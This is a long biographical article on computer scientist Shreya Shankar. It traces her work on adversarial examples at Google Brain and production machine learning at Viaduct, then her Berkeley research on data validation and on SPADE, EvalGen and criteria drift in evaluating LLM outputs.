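# Shreya Shankar: from Stanford and machine learning engineering to research on data systems

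## Stanford, Google Brain and Viaduct

Shreya Shankar is a computer scientist who works on data systems, the software that stores, processes and retrieves large amounts of data. She completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2026 and is now a visiting assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Shreya Shankar*. Most of her research is about how people can tell whether software built on learned models does what they want.

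A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. As a student, Shankar worked on one that used the text of a Facebook page or profile to predict whether it belonged to a politician. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit examples with known answers. Other software fetches the raw data, cleans it and formats it for the model, then checks the model's results and passes them on. Engineers call the whole chain a pipeline. A model is in production once people rely on its outputs regularly, so that somebody has to respond when it fails. A large language model (LLM) is a model that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produces text in response to a written prompt. LLMs dominate Shankar's later research but play little part in the years before her doctorate.

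Shankar told the software company Anaconda that textbooks present machine learning in four steps: collect data, train a model, validate it on examples held back from training, and deploy it. Holding examples back guards against overfitting, in which a model matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. Shankar began her career researching models themselves, and in her first full-time job her attention shifted to everything around them.

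### Stanford and Facebook

Shankar arrived at Stanford University intending to study economics. In her first autumn she also took introductory computer science because the students around her were all taking it. She told the podcast Datacast that she decided to major in computer science because the course was so well taught and she attended so few of her economics lectures. She also started teaching in her first year, with final-year and graduate students in her group, and says the job taught her to explain technical ideas to non-technical people.

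Shankar concentrated in systems for her bachelor's degree and in artificial intelligence for her master's, according to Superb AI's *Episode 10*. Systems covers operating systems, databases and other software that programs depend on. Her favourite course was an advanced operating systems course in which students read papers on system design every week. She recommends the systems track more as practice in learning things that look daunting at first than for any particular technique, and she notes that its principles have long been fundamental to computing. The choice mattered later because most of the difficulties she met in industry were systems difficulties.

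She also co-directed she++, a student organisation that encouraged women to consider careers in technology. Its largest programme in her time paired high school students with college mentors, who helped them set up hackathons or summer camps in their home towns. Each year it flew 25 to 30 of the students to the San Francisco Bay Area to visit technology companies. Shankar attributed the shortage of women in the field partly to a lack of visible examples. When she reached college, she had not thought she could be an engineer because she had seen so few women doing the job. When she was hiring engineers herself, she told Datacast that technology companies had plenty of women as chief executives or marketing chiefs, but far fewer who wrote code and designed systems day to day.

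Shankar spent a summer at Facebook as a software engineering intern, working on tools that helped elected representatives reach their constituents. She did not much like the work and felt she had no distinctive skill to bring to it. Her manager moved her towards a mixed role with designers and product managers, and she ended the summer with a two-week data science project, the politician classifier described above. She considered the internship worthwhile because it taught her in three months what she might otherwise have taken three years to learn.

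### Adversarial examples at Google Brain

Shankar describes her start in research as almost complete luck. A manager at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, wanted an undergraduate researcher and contacted her. The research was on machine learning security, which in 2017 attracted a lot of interest but, in her view, not much novel work.

That field mainly studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model makes a mistake. In the standard illustration, a researcher adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier (a model that assigns pictures to categories) labels the result a gibbon. The pattern looks like noise to a person. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute it by working out which direction of change in each pixel makes the wrong label more probable, taking a small step that way, and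 repeating.

Nobody has the parameters of a human brain, so this method cannot produce adversarial examples for people directly. But adversarial examples often transfer: a picture made to fool one model will often fool another with a different design or different training data, and does so more reliably if it was made to fool several models at once. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples also transfer to people. Shankar is the second of the paper's seven authors and is listed with a Stanford affiliation.

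The team designed its pictures to fool ten classifiers at once. It also added a layer that blurred each image away from the centre, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack would not depend on detail that a viewer could not see. For an original picture X and a wrong category y, the team searched for the altered picture X′ that minimised −log P(y | X′), where P is the probability that the classifiers assign to the category. This made the wrong answer as probable as possible. The team fixed the size of the largest change to any pixel, setting it at 32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 in the main condition. Viewers could notice a change of that size, but with time to look they would generally still name the right animal.

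Thirty-eight people took part. Each sat 61 centimetres from a screen, looked at a cross in the middle, and then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed immediately by high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing of the image. They pressed one of two buttons to say, for instance, whether the picture showed a cat or a dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The exposure was kept short so that people would make some errors even on clean pictures, which allows a small additional effect to show up in their accuracy. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which researchers think makes human vision behave more like the classifiers, in which signals travel in only one direction.

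Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so a fall in accuracy would prove little by itself. The team therefore used two controls. In one, it turned the computed pattern upside down before adding it, so the amount and texture of the noise stayed almost the same but the pattern no longer matched the image. In the other, it showed an image that fitted neither of the two options, such as an aeroplane when the choices were cat and dog, and added a pattern meant to push people towards "dog". Both answers were wrong, so the team could test whether the pattern affected which one people chose.

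Participants chose the answer the pattern favoured more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. When one of the answers was correct, they made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on altered pictures than on those with the pattern upside down. Averaged over all trials, the difference in accuracy between the upright and upside-down patterns was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

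The aeroplane control is the more persuasive of the two, because damage to an image cannot by itself explain why people lean towards one particular wrong answer. But the result only covers glimpses of well under a tenth of a second, and the typical picture did not fool anyone who had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback in the brain may make people more robust, or that people may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody can yet build from one-directional models. They did not decide between these explanations, and they ran no controlled test of how the patterns work.

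To count errors, the team treated the label that people had given to the clean picture as correct. The team acknowledged in the paper that this was an assumption, and that an attempt to fool viewers with unlimited time would need a better standard than human labelling. Shankar met the same difficulty again years later, when the human graders had no settled answer to give.

Shankar is probably also the first author of a second Google Brain paper from the period (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017). The name matches and the first author has a Google address, though biographies of Shankar mention only the security research. *No Classification without Representation* examined where the images in two widely used training collections, Open Images and ImageNet, came from. The team could identify a country for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. Of those, more than 32% came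 from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe, while 1% came from China and 2% from India. In ImageNet, about 45% of the images whose country the team could identify came from the United States.

To see whether this mattered, the team asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures from their own communities that matched given labels. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label their photographs of bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. Shankar and colleagues acknowledged that the helpers used web search, which itself relies partly on image classifiers, so the sample may have left out the pictures that classifiers handle worst. They did not blame the makers of the collections, who had built them for particular purposes, but the later use of the collections for other purposes. Finding the problem required looking at the data, because the classifier's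 design would not have revealed it.

### From research to Viaduct

After finishing her undergraduate studies, Shankar had to choose between a doctorate and a job. A doctorate appealed to her, and Lezzaik, in *Choosing between a PhD in Computer Science and Industry*, quotes her description of a doctoral student as "your own boss", with a few years of stability and clear mentorship. But the application put her off, and she went to a startup instead. In a podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Shreya Shankar*, she recalled trying to write a statement of purpose about robustness and the deployment of machine learning systems, and realising that she did not really know what the words meant because she had no experience of either.

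The startup was Viaduct, which builds software that lets vehicle manufacturers manage and analyse data from their connected vehicles. Sources differ on whether Shankar joined before or after finishing her master's degree. In *About Me*, she places both Stanford degrees before all of her jobs. But when the podcast Machine Learning Engineered released an interview with her on 20 October 2020, she was working at Viaduct and still a master's student, and a talk biography from the University of Washington has her joining the startup after her undergraduate degree. She most likely joined Viaduct after her bachelor's degree and finished her master's while working there.

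She was the company's first machine learning engineer, and by her account the team grew eight- or ninefold while she was there. The first surprise was about training. Shankar had expected the core of the job to be building an initial model, which takes a lot of human attention because someone has to try one set of inputs, look at the results, and try another. But once a model is in production, engineers have to retrain it repeatedly on newer data, and a company can't put in the same labour each time. She came to see the job as automating the retraining and connecting the model to the rest of the pipeline, and she put less energy into modelling for its own sake.

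The second problem was sharing knowledge as new colleagues joined. Data scientists working on the same prediction task each learn things that the others need to know, such as that a certain set of features (the input variables that a model uses) does not help, or that a data source is corrupt and should not be used to build features. At Viaduct, such knowledge tended to end up in a stream of Slack messages, and people joined and left often enough that keeping it current was a problem in itself. Shankar told Datacast that coding the algorithms was far easier than building systems that let several people work on their models without losing their results.

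A client might also send a file in the same layout every day and then one day switch the order of the columns. If the third column was supposed to hold mileage but now held engine temperature, the program might well still run, since both are numbers, but return a worse prediction. Viaduct's own pipelines also sometimes failed, for instance when no rented computers were available, and left whole sets of values empty. Shankar did not claim that every such fault did damage, but engineers could not easily tell which ones did. When a model's performance slipped by 2%, there were many possible causes, and she called finding the right one "a nightmare".

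These are one engineer's recollections of one company, but they explain the view she was expressing publicly by 2020. She told Datacast that machine learning in practice is much more about the data than the models, and that the largest gains came from adding a new source of data or changing how a team divides its examples between training and testing. She also wanted companies to close the gap between data scientists, who care about finding something useful in the data, and engineers, who care about the tools.

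Shankar was also writing essays on her own website. The notes to her October 2020 interview, Machine Learning Engineered's *Shreya Shankar*, link to several of them. "Reflecting on a year of making machine learning actually useful" is linked to the discussion of why production is so hard, which went on to cover a checklist for building production models, the reproducibility of results and the monitoring of models after release. In "Get rid of AI Saviorism", Shankar wanted her field to stop casting itself as the rescuer of other people. She and the host spent nearly ten minutes on the subject.

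While at Viaduct, she also did her first public work with LLMs. She and a few others released GPT-3 Sandbox, a free library that helped people start building on GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI had opened to outside developers in 2020. She told Datacast that OpenAI could come to rent out models the way Amazon Web Services rents out computing, to companies that would once have built their own.

She stayed at Viaduct for about two years. Around 2021 she left to do a doctorate at Berkeley in databases rather than machine learning, because so many of the problems she had seen at Viaduct looked to her like old data management problems.

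## Berkeley research on machine learning in production

### A doctorate in databases

Shankar also chose her field partly because of where she could publish. Much of what she wanted to study involved no model training, and she told Weights & Biases that machine learning conferences seemed to want papers only from people who trained models. She thought database researchers were more open to new kinds of work because the data and systems in their field had already changed several times. She also saw little point in training large models at a university. In Latent Space's *Grounded Research*, a 2023 podcast interview, she recalled that at Google Brain she could start an experiment and it would run. Doctoral students had nothing like those resources, and she said anyone who wanted to train language models should not be at Berkeley.

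Her adviser was Aditya Parameswaran, who helped found Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and was still its co-director in June 2025, according to the software company PromptQL (2025). EPIC stands for Effective Programming, Interaction, and Computation with Data, according to Data People, a blog by researchers affiliated with the lab. It came out of an earlier Berkeley lab, RISELab, which launched in January 2017 with the mission of enabling machines to take intelligent actions quickly. RISELab's principal investigator at the time was Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, and Joseph Hellerstein was among its directors, according to BigDATAwire (2017).

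Shankar says RISELab split in two around 2022. One half became Sky Lab, which works on running computing jobs on whichever company's cloud is cheapest and has room. The other became EPIC, which works on data tools, including tools for people who write little or no code. She placed her research closer to EPIC because she wanted to help people reason about the systems they build. She describes her doctorate as one in database management systems "with a human-centered focus", and one of her first large projects at Berkeley consisted of interviews.

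### Interviews with 18 engineers

Shankar had worried that if she left industry, she would build systems without knowing whether anyone needed them. So she spent about a year and a half, alongside other work, studying what machine learning engineers did and where they got stuck. She ran the study with Rolando Garcia, who shared first authorship, and with Hellerstein and Parameswaran. They first reported it in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), then presented a revised version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), at CSCW, a conference on how people work together using computers. The later title adapts a remark by one of the engineers. The 2024 paper acknowledges support from Shankar's NDSEG fellowship, a US Defense Department award for doctoral students.

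All 18 engineers had been responsible for a model in production. The team found the first six mainly through the professors' contacts, which skewed the group towards large companies and the western United States. To correct this, the team advertised in online communities and sought out people at smaller companies. The final group had six people each from companies with fewer than 100 employees, mid-sized companies and companies with 1,000 or more employees, but 12 of the 18 were still in the western United States. They worked on applications including self-driving cars, banking, advertising and chatbots.

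Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and used open-ended questions about topics ranging from how the engineer built models to what happened when one failed. Two researchers separately read the transcripts and attached short labels, called codes, to passages. They compared their codes, merged duplicates and grouped related ones, so that "A/B testing" (comparing two versions on live users) and "scenario testing" both went under testing. In this method, which social scientists call grounded theory, the categories come from the transcripts, and the researchers use them to decide whom to interview next and what to ask. By the sixteenth interview, the main themes had stopped changing.

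The team divided the engineers' work into four stages:

- **Data preparation:** collecting, cleaning and labelling data, mostly on a schedule.
- **Experimentation:** trying changes to the data or the model that might improve its predictions.
- **Evaluation and deployment:** testing a change, releasing it to a small share of users, and widening the release if it does well.
- **Monitoring and response:** watching the live pipeline and repairing it when something breaks.

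Software retrained most models automatically, but people decided whether a new version should reach more users, and they kept changing the tests as new failures turned up. The researchers had expected the later stages to run largely by themselves. At one small company, three people met every week to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples for future testing. The same company's model kept misidentifying the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. An engineer added a rule to catch similar spellings, because relabelling the training data and retraining would have been far more work. Such rules piled up in many pipelines, and engineers were afraid to remove them in case something else broke.

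In the 2022 version, Shankar and her colleagues named three things that they thought determined whether a deployment succeeded. Velocity is how quickly engineers can try an idea, for instance by training a model within a day of thinking of it. One manager of self-driving car engineers called the rate of experiments the team's most important measure of performance. Validation here means testing changes and dropping bad ideas as early as possible, before many users see them. A financial technology company released a chatbot to a very small share of traffic and added a rule whenever an employee spotted an odd reply. Versioning means keeping track of versions of models and data so that engineers can compare them or go back to one. At an advertising company, engineers switched to a simpler model if the main one's performance dropped, until somebody had repaired the main one.

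These aims can conflict. At a retail company, every engineer working on one model had their own slightly different copy of the program that evaluated it. This was quick, but the engineers were no longer judging the model by the same test, and the company had to standardise the program. In the 2024 version, visibility replaced validation as the second of the three. Visibility means that everyone affected by a model can see what is happening along the whole pipeline. For example, one engineer found that data meant to cover 50 US states covered only 40, and could then ask about the other ten.

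Eighteen long interviews can show what kinds of problem exist and how engineers explain their choices, but they are poor evidence of how common anything is. Ten of these engineers described releasing models in stages, which does not mean that ten in eighteen companies do so. The evidence is weaker still for the claim that velocity, validation and versioning govern success, because everyone in the study had already got a model into production. Testing that claim would require comparing these teams with teams that failed. Shankar told Weights & Biases that the group was biased towards production pipelines, and she and her colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had set out to find shared patterns "rather than to predict or explain".

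### Models as views

The interviews changed Shankar's view of the main technical problem. Before them, she had been thinking about distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data. For example, a model that predicts what shoppers will buy gets worse as tastes change. Machine learning researchers often try to build models that can withstand such changes.

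Shankar compares the problem to one that database engineers have dealt with for decades. Suppose a shop keeps a record of every sale and wants a list of its ten best-selling products. Running the query that produces the list is slow, so the database stores the result, which engineers call a materialised view. As new sales come in, the list goes stale, and the database has to run the query again. In Shankar's comparison, the training data is the sales record, training is the query, and the model is the stored result. She asked why not just recompute the model, if that is enough to bring it up to date.

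Many of the engineers already retrained their models regularly. One company retrained a model every hour and another every few months, but nobody described a scientific method for choosing the interval. An engineer at a recommendation company noticed that training took three or four hours and started each run when the last one finished. Shankar estimated that retraining resolved roughly 80% of complaints about a model's predictions. When the team asked for an example of a problem caused by gradual drift, an engineer at a website-building company could not think of a good one.

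The comparison has limits, because a database can rerun a query at any time, while engineers often have to wait for the correct answers before they can retrain. An engineer in finance said feedback always arrived at least two weeks late. Gradual change also broke some hand-made parts of pipelines, such as the boundaries an engineer had chosen for sorting numbers into groups. Shankar and her colleagues concluded that anything that summarises data, including the cleaning code around the model, needs regular refitting.

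Retraining is also risky when the new data is wrong. Suppose a bug in an app records every video as muted for a day. The model makes bad predictions that day because its inputs are false. It then retrains on that day's data and adjusts to nobody having the sound on. Engineers usually test a new model on examples held back from the latest data, but those examples contain the same bug, so the model passes. When someone fixes the bug, the model's performance changes again because it has adjusted to the false data. The more often a company retrains, the more likely it is to do so before anyone has found the fault. Shankar had seen corrupted data at Viaduct, and after the interviews she made it the centre of her research.

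### Data validation at Meta

Data validation means checking that data entering a pipeline is complete and well formed before a model uses it. During an internship at Meta in 2022, Shankar worked on a system that automated these checks and warned engineers before a damaged model replaced a good one. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the work, and a later version, "Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning", appeared at the CIKM conference the same year.

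Meta's engineers already had a simple check that alerted the engineer on duty when the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually stopped using the method.

False alarms become more frequent as the number of features grows. If a check gives a false alarm once in a thousand days, an engineer monitoring one feature would see one about every three years. With 100 features and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 10,000 features, the engineer should expect ten a day, and the chance of a day without any is less than one in 10,000. If the system checks six properties of each feature, the expected number rises to 60. Making each check less sensitive reduces false alarms but also causes the system to miss real failures.

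Real features are also correlated. A video service may record separately whether someone watched for one second, two seconds or five, so one disturbance can set off several alerts. Many alerts that correctly report bad data are still useless, because a model can often predict just as well without an unimportant feature. Shankar and her colleagues therefore counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it did noticeably worse afterwards.

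Their method, called GATE, works on short summaries of the data, since a day's full data could run to several petabytes (millions of gigabytes). For each feature and each day, it records six statistics:

- the share of values that are filled in
- the average
- the spread around the average
- the number of different values
- how often the most common value occurs
- how far the whole distribution has moved since the day before

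GATE then compares each statistic with its own recent history by calculating a z-score:

z = (today's value − average of the past seven days) ÷ standard deviation of the past seven days

If a feature is usually 98% complete, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and today it is 90% complete, its z-score is −8, far outside its normal range.

Next, GATE groups features whose statistics tend to move together and averages the size of their z-scores within each group. Averaging limits the effect of one odd feature among many but lets a fault that hits a whole group stand out. This produces a list of numbers for each day, six per group. GATE measures how far today's list is from those of the most similar earlier days that did not end in a failure, and raises an alert if the distance is unusually large. Because it keeps each past day separate, it can match a Saturday with other Saturdays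 instead of with a weekly average.

The team tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 features. The models predicted whether a person would click on recommended media. The engineers cared most about precision (the share of alerts that point to a real failure) when the system catches 90% of failures. GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier automatic method by Redyuk and colleagues.

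The average combines very different results from the two sets. Precision was 2.9 times as high on the set with fewer failures but only 1.3 times as high on the other, where around half the days were bad and even a crude method would often be right. On that set, the older method did slightly better when the team averaged precision over all levels of sensitivity. The larger gain is also based on few failures, between 17% and 33% of days depending on the definition, or roughly five to ten days in a month. GATE also needs at least a week of history before its alerts are informative, and the team recommended simpler checks for pipelines with few features.

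GATE did help engineers diagnose at least one real fault. A model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days, and nobody could find the cause because most of the features looked odd in some way. When engineers looked at the group of features that GATE ranked as most abnormal, they saw that many had names related to audio and realised the cause was a sound bug.

### What LLMs changed

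The interviews took place in the 2021–22 academic year, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Instagram data dates from the summer of 2022. The findings mainly concern models that a company trains on its own data and can retrain when it wants. Teams that use another company's LLM usually can't retrain it. Shankar told Latent Space in 2023 that such teams kept rewriting their prompts and often had software insert the latest relevant database entries into them. This gives the model new information without changing its parameters.

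She thought the rest of the work looked familiar, because teams still had to track versions, watch for failures and patch them with rules. The financial technology company in the interview study had already run into a problem that would become familiar to LLM users. When customers asked its chatbot for a business's opening hours, the language model might make up a time, so engineers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. Shankar expected people to be impressed by LLM prototypes and then frustrated by the data management needed to make them useful. Researchers affiliated with EPIC made a similar argument in Data People (2024), writing that LLMs "will only take you so far" without ideas from database research and the study of how people use computers.

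Checking results became harder with LLMs. GATE could compare today's numbers with last week's because each feature had a fixed place and meaning in a table. An LLM may answer the same question in many acceptable ways, and a wrong answer can be as well formed as a right one. Shankar next worked on assertions, which are automatic pass-or-fail checks on individual outputs.

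## Matching automated evaluators to human judgment

### Assertions from prompt edits

Suppose a film streaming service uses an LLM to write each customer a short note about why they might like a film. One assertion could check that the note is under 100 words, and another that it mentions the film's genre. Such checks are easy to run, but developers find it hard to decide which ones they need, because doing so requires predicting how the LLM will fail. Shankar's first system for this problem, SPADE, infers which checks are needed from the successive drafts of the developer's prompt.

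A developer who sees an LLM-written note that mentions a customer's ethnicity will probably add a line to the prompt forbidding such mentions. The LLM may still disobey on some inputs, so every output is worth checking against that instruction. In a talk for MLOps Community, Shankar said that prompt edits reveal both what people care about and what LLMs get wrong.

In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) began with the edit histories of 19 pipelines from users of LangChain, a company that helps people build software on LLMs. They sorted the edits into types, such as instructions to include something, leave something out or keep to a length. About 65% of the labels they assigned concerned the task's content, and the rest concerned structure, such as the output's format.

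SPADE checks every edit, because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money and still expect the LLM to follow it. For each edit, it asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to list criteria that a good output should meet, then to write a Python function that tests each one. Some functions count words or search for a phrase. Others send the output to an LLM with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the note is concise. Code or a prompted LLM that grades another model's outputs is an evaluator, and practitioners call an LLM in this role an LLM judge.

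This often produces more than 50 assertions from a few edits. Many are duplicates, and some fail good outputs. When the team kept every candidate, every output failed at least one assertion, so the set was useless.

SPADE therefore uses outputs that the developer has marked good or bad to choose a smaller set. It searches for the fewest assertions that together catch a required share of the bad outputs without wrongly failing too many good ones. But the labelled outputs may not include every kind of failure. If none of them is over 100 words, the length check catches nothing and the search would drop it. To prevent this, a second version of SPADE minimises a total that counts both the assertions it chooses and those it leaves out that no chosen assertion makes redundant. Dropping the length check then doesn't lower the total, but dropping a check that the output is a list does if another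 chosen assertion requires a list of at least two items.

The team tested this version on nine pipelines, with about 75 labelled outputs each. It compared SPADE with a simpler rule that kept every assertion that wrongly failed at most 25% of good outputs on its own. On average, SPADE kept 42% of the candidates, compared with 56% for the simpler rule, and its sets wrongly failed 10% of good outputs, compared with 32%. The paper reports these differences as 14% and 21%, but they are percentage points. SPADE's sets also caught fewer of the bad outputs, 93% compared with nearly 100%.

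The trade-off was greatest in a pipeline that suggested outfits. The simpler rule kept 67 assertions, which together wrongly failed 88% of the good outputs. SPADE kept 40, which wrongly failed 22% of the good outputs but caught only 62% of the bad ones, compared with 97% under the simpler rule. The team measured the assertions on the same outputs it had used to choose them, so they might do worse on new outputs.

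LangChain offers SPADE within LangSmith, its developer platform. The paper's abstract reports use on over 2,000 pipelines, a figure that comes from runs of a public web app that Shankar, Li and colleagues (2023) announced on LangChain's blog. The app generated candidate assertions but did not select among them, and most runs involved a single version of a prompt, so they contained no edits to learn from. Users downloaded the assertions in 48 runs, though others may have copied them from the screen. The outfit pipeline is better evidence of practical use, since the startup behind it was running SPADE's assertions on tens of thousands of outputs a day.

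In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) later released a collection of 2,087 prompts from developers who used LangChain's tools, along with 12,623 corresponding criteria. It was five times the size of earlier collections, and the team used part of it to test how well different models propose relevant assertions.

### EvalGen

SPADE infers a developer's criteria without checking whether they are right, a step that Shankar's next system, EvalGen, adds. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Björn Hartmann, Parameswaran and Ian Arawjo presented EvalGen in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. The title refers to the need to check LLM judges, which can make the same kinds of mistake as the models they grade.

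EvalGen works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language. The developer edits, deletes or adds to them, and decides whether code or an LLM judge should test each one.
2. GPT-4 writes one or more candidate evaluators for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the pipeline's outputs.
3. While they run, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that look likely to be bad and outputs that look likely to be good.
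4. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the candidate that best matches the grades. It then shows the developer a report card for the whole set.

The report card depends on two measures, which EvalGen combines into a third. The developer's grades determine which outputs count as good or bad:

- **Coverage** = bad outputs that at least one assertion fails ÷ all bad outputs
- **False failure rate** = good outputs that at least one assertion fails ÷ all good outputs
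- **Alignment** = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Suppose a developer grades 20 outputs and marks 8 bad and 12 good. An evaluator catches 6 of the 8 bad ones, so its coverage is 0.75. It also fails 6 of the 12 good ones, so its false failure rate is 0.5. Its alignment is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.6. This evaluator matches the developer's grades on 12 of the 20 outputs. An evaluator that passed everything would also match 12, but its alignment would be 0 because it would catch no bad outputs.

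Alignment here means agreement between an evaluator and its user. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. Shankar has no known public position on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation.

Before showing EvalGen to users, the team compared it with SPADE on two pipelines. One extracted facts from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, and the other wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. SPADE received grades for all the outputs, while EvalGen received 16 grades per pipeline, along with criteria the researchers had chosen. On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four assertions, and SPADE caught 49% with nine. On the medical pipeline they did equally well, though EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE used five.

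Neither system was accurate enough to leave unsupervised. Both missed two-thirds of the bad medical outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good product descriptions. The comparison still suggests that a person who picks the right criteria can avoid a lot of grading.

### Criteria drift

The team then watched nine people use EvalGen. These were the first nine respondents to a Twitter post who had built LLM pipelines for a company or product. Each had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working. They started with 100 tweets and a pipeline that picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched to a different task.

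Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the criteria EvalGen suggested, but they were less satisfied with the evaluators. Their ratings of whether the assertions matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, with a median of 4. Several found LLM judges harder to trust than code, mainly because code was easier to edit.

Some of the mismatches arose because participants interpreted the same criterion differently. Everyone had a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet said "#Nike", one participant did not want the pipeline to extract Nike at all, while another was happy with Nike as long as the # was gone. Both received the same function, which checked for the # character and suited only the second participant. More grading could not have fixed this, because all the candidate functions for that rule had a similar fault.

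The participants also changed their minds as they graded. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

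Shankar and her colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's grading standards caused by grading outputs. People need criteria before they can grade, but they work out their criteria partly by grading.

Criteria drift differs from carelessness. A careless grader misapplies a standard, so a second look or a vote among several graders can correct the mistake. With criteria drift, the early grade may have been right by the standard the person held at the time. One participant twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. A check for careless grading would not have flagged those grades, even though they no longer reflected the participant's opinion.

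Criteria drift is also different from a change in the model. Replacing the LLM behind a pipeline can change the outputs even if everyone's standards stay the same. Shankar and colleagues noted in a preprint of the paper that such a change can cause criteria drift by giving people new behaviour to react to. In the study, though, people revised their standards while reviewing outputs the LLM had already produced.

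This makes it hard to validate an evaluator. The usual method is to collect human grades, treat them as the correct answers, and measure how often the evaluator agrees with them. If standards depend on the outputs people have seen, those grades reflect only what the graders wanted at the time. An evaluator could match all of them and still be wrong by the standard the same people hold 50 outputs later, so no fixed set of grades can fully validate it.

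Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would solve this, because their participants were adapting to the outputs and a live pipeline keeps producing new ones. They compared the graders to judges in court, who keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. The 40-minute sessions were too short to test that prediction. Most participants also graded outputs for a task the researchers had given them, and people may have firmer standards for their own products. The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't establish how long the drift lasts or how many grades it changes.

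### Teaching error analysis

Shankar and Hamel Husain, an AI engineer, teach a paid course on "evals", the practitioners' term for systematically measuring how well an AI application works. Willison (2025) recommended the course's advice in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a few months after the course began. By their own count, Shankar and Husain had taught more than 2,000 engineers and product managers by September 2025 and more than 5,000 by September 2026.

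The course teaches a cycle of analysing failures, measuring the important ones and improving the product. It starts with error analysis, which Husain, in *AI Evals*, calls the most important activity in evals. Someone who knows the subject reads traces, full records of what happened between a user's first request and the final response. They write a free-form note about whatever went wrong, then group the notes into types of failure and count them. Shankar had used much the same method on transcripts of her interviews with engineers.

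Husain advises people to review about 100 traces, reading at least the first 30 without AI suggestions. They can stop when new traces no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones. This stopping rule assumes that criteria settle at least for a while, which is doubtful according to the EvalGen paper. The course addresses this with advice to repeat the analysis regularly.

Only some failures need an automated evaluator. If an assistant cancels orders, code can check that it chose the right order. If judging the failure requires judgment, Husain recommends an LLM judge and 100 to 200 outputs that a trusted expert has marked pass or fail for that one failure. Developers can put 10–20% of these in the judge's prompt as examples and use 40–45% to refine it. They keep the rest for a single final test, to guard against overfitting. After changing the product, they rerun the evaluators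 to see whether it improved.

Husain estimates that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on projects he and Shankar had worked on. He tells teams to expect to spend most of their effort understanding failures rather than building automated checks.

In *Case Study*, Husain (2026) describes how Lucas Machado Rocha, who was improving a lesson planner for the Brazilian education nonprofit Nova Escola, wrote a list of criteria before doing any error analysis. Most of the failures on the list never occurred, so the team labelled data it did not need. The planner also sometimes produced two learning goals instead of one, and the team built an eval for this problem even though it had a simple fix. The case supports reading outputs before writing criteria. It is weaker evidence for criteria drift, because it shows that Rocha's criteria were irrelevant, not that his standards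 changed.

Shankar and Husain have also written a book based on this approach, *Evals for AI Engineers*. The publisher's page gives its date as October 2026 (Shankar and Husain, 2026), and the bookseller Adlibris lists it for 31 October. These are scheduled dates and do not establish that the book came out on time.

### How much to automate

Shankar argues against leaving error analysis entirely to an LLM. In the podcast interview *How to Master AI Evals*, she described a classroom demonstration in which she and Husain paste a trace into ChatGPT and ask whether the assistant was correct. ChatGPT says yes and misses the subtler problems.

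In 2026 Shankar was teaching people to use AI for much of the work that supports human judgment. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) summarises a session in which she demonstrated Error Discovery, a tool that runs alongside a person reading traces. The person writes the notes, while an AI agent updates the list of failure types, searches earlier traces for each new type, and picks which trace to show next. Husain warns that if the agent suggests problems too early, its guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to spot.

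Shankar told the podcast Behind the Craft in August 2026 that coming up with the rubric (the list of criteria) is the hardest part of evals. In October she told The Analytics Engineering Podcast that nobody starts building an LLM pipeline with labels, but people can supply them as they go. She also said that if an AI does something unexpectedly good, she wants to change her rubric to rely on it. This means criteria drift can raise a standard as well as relax it.

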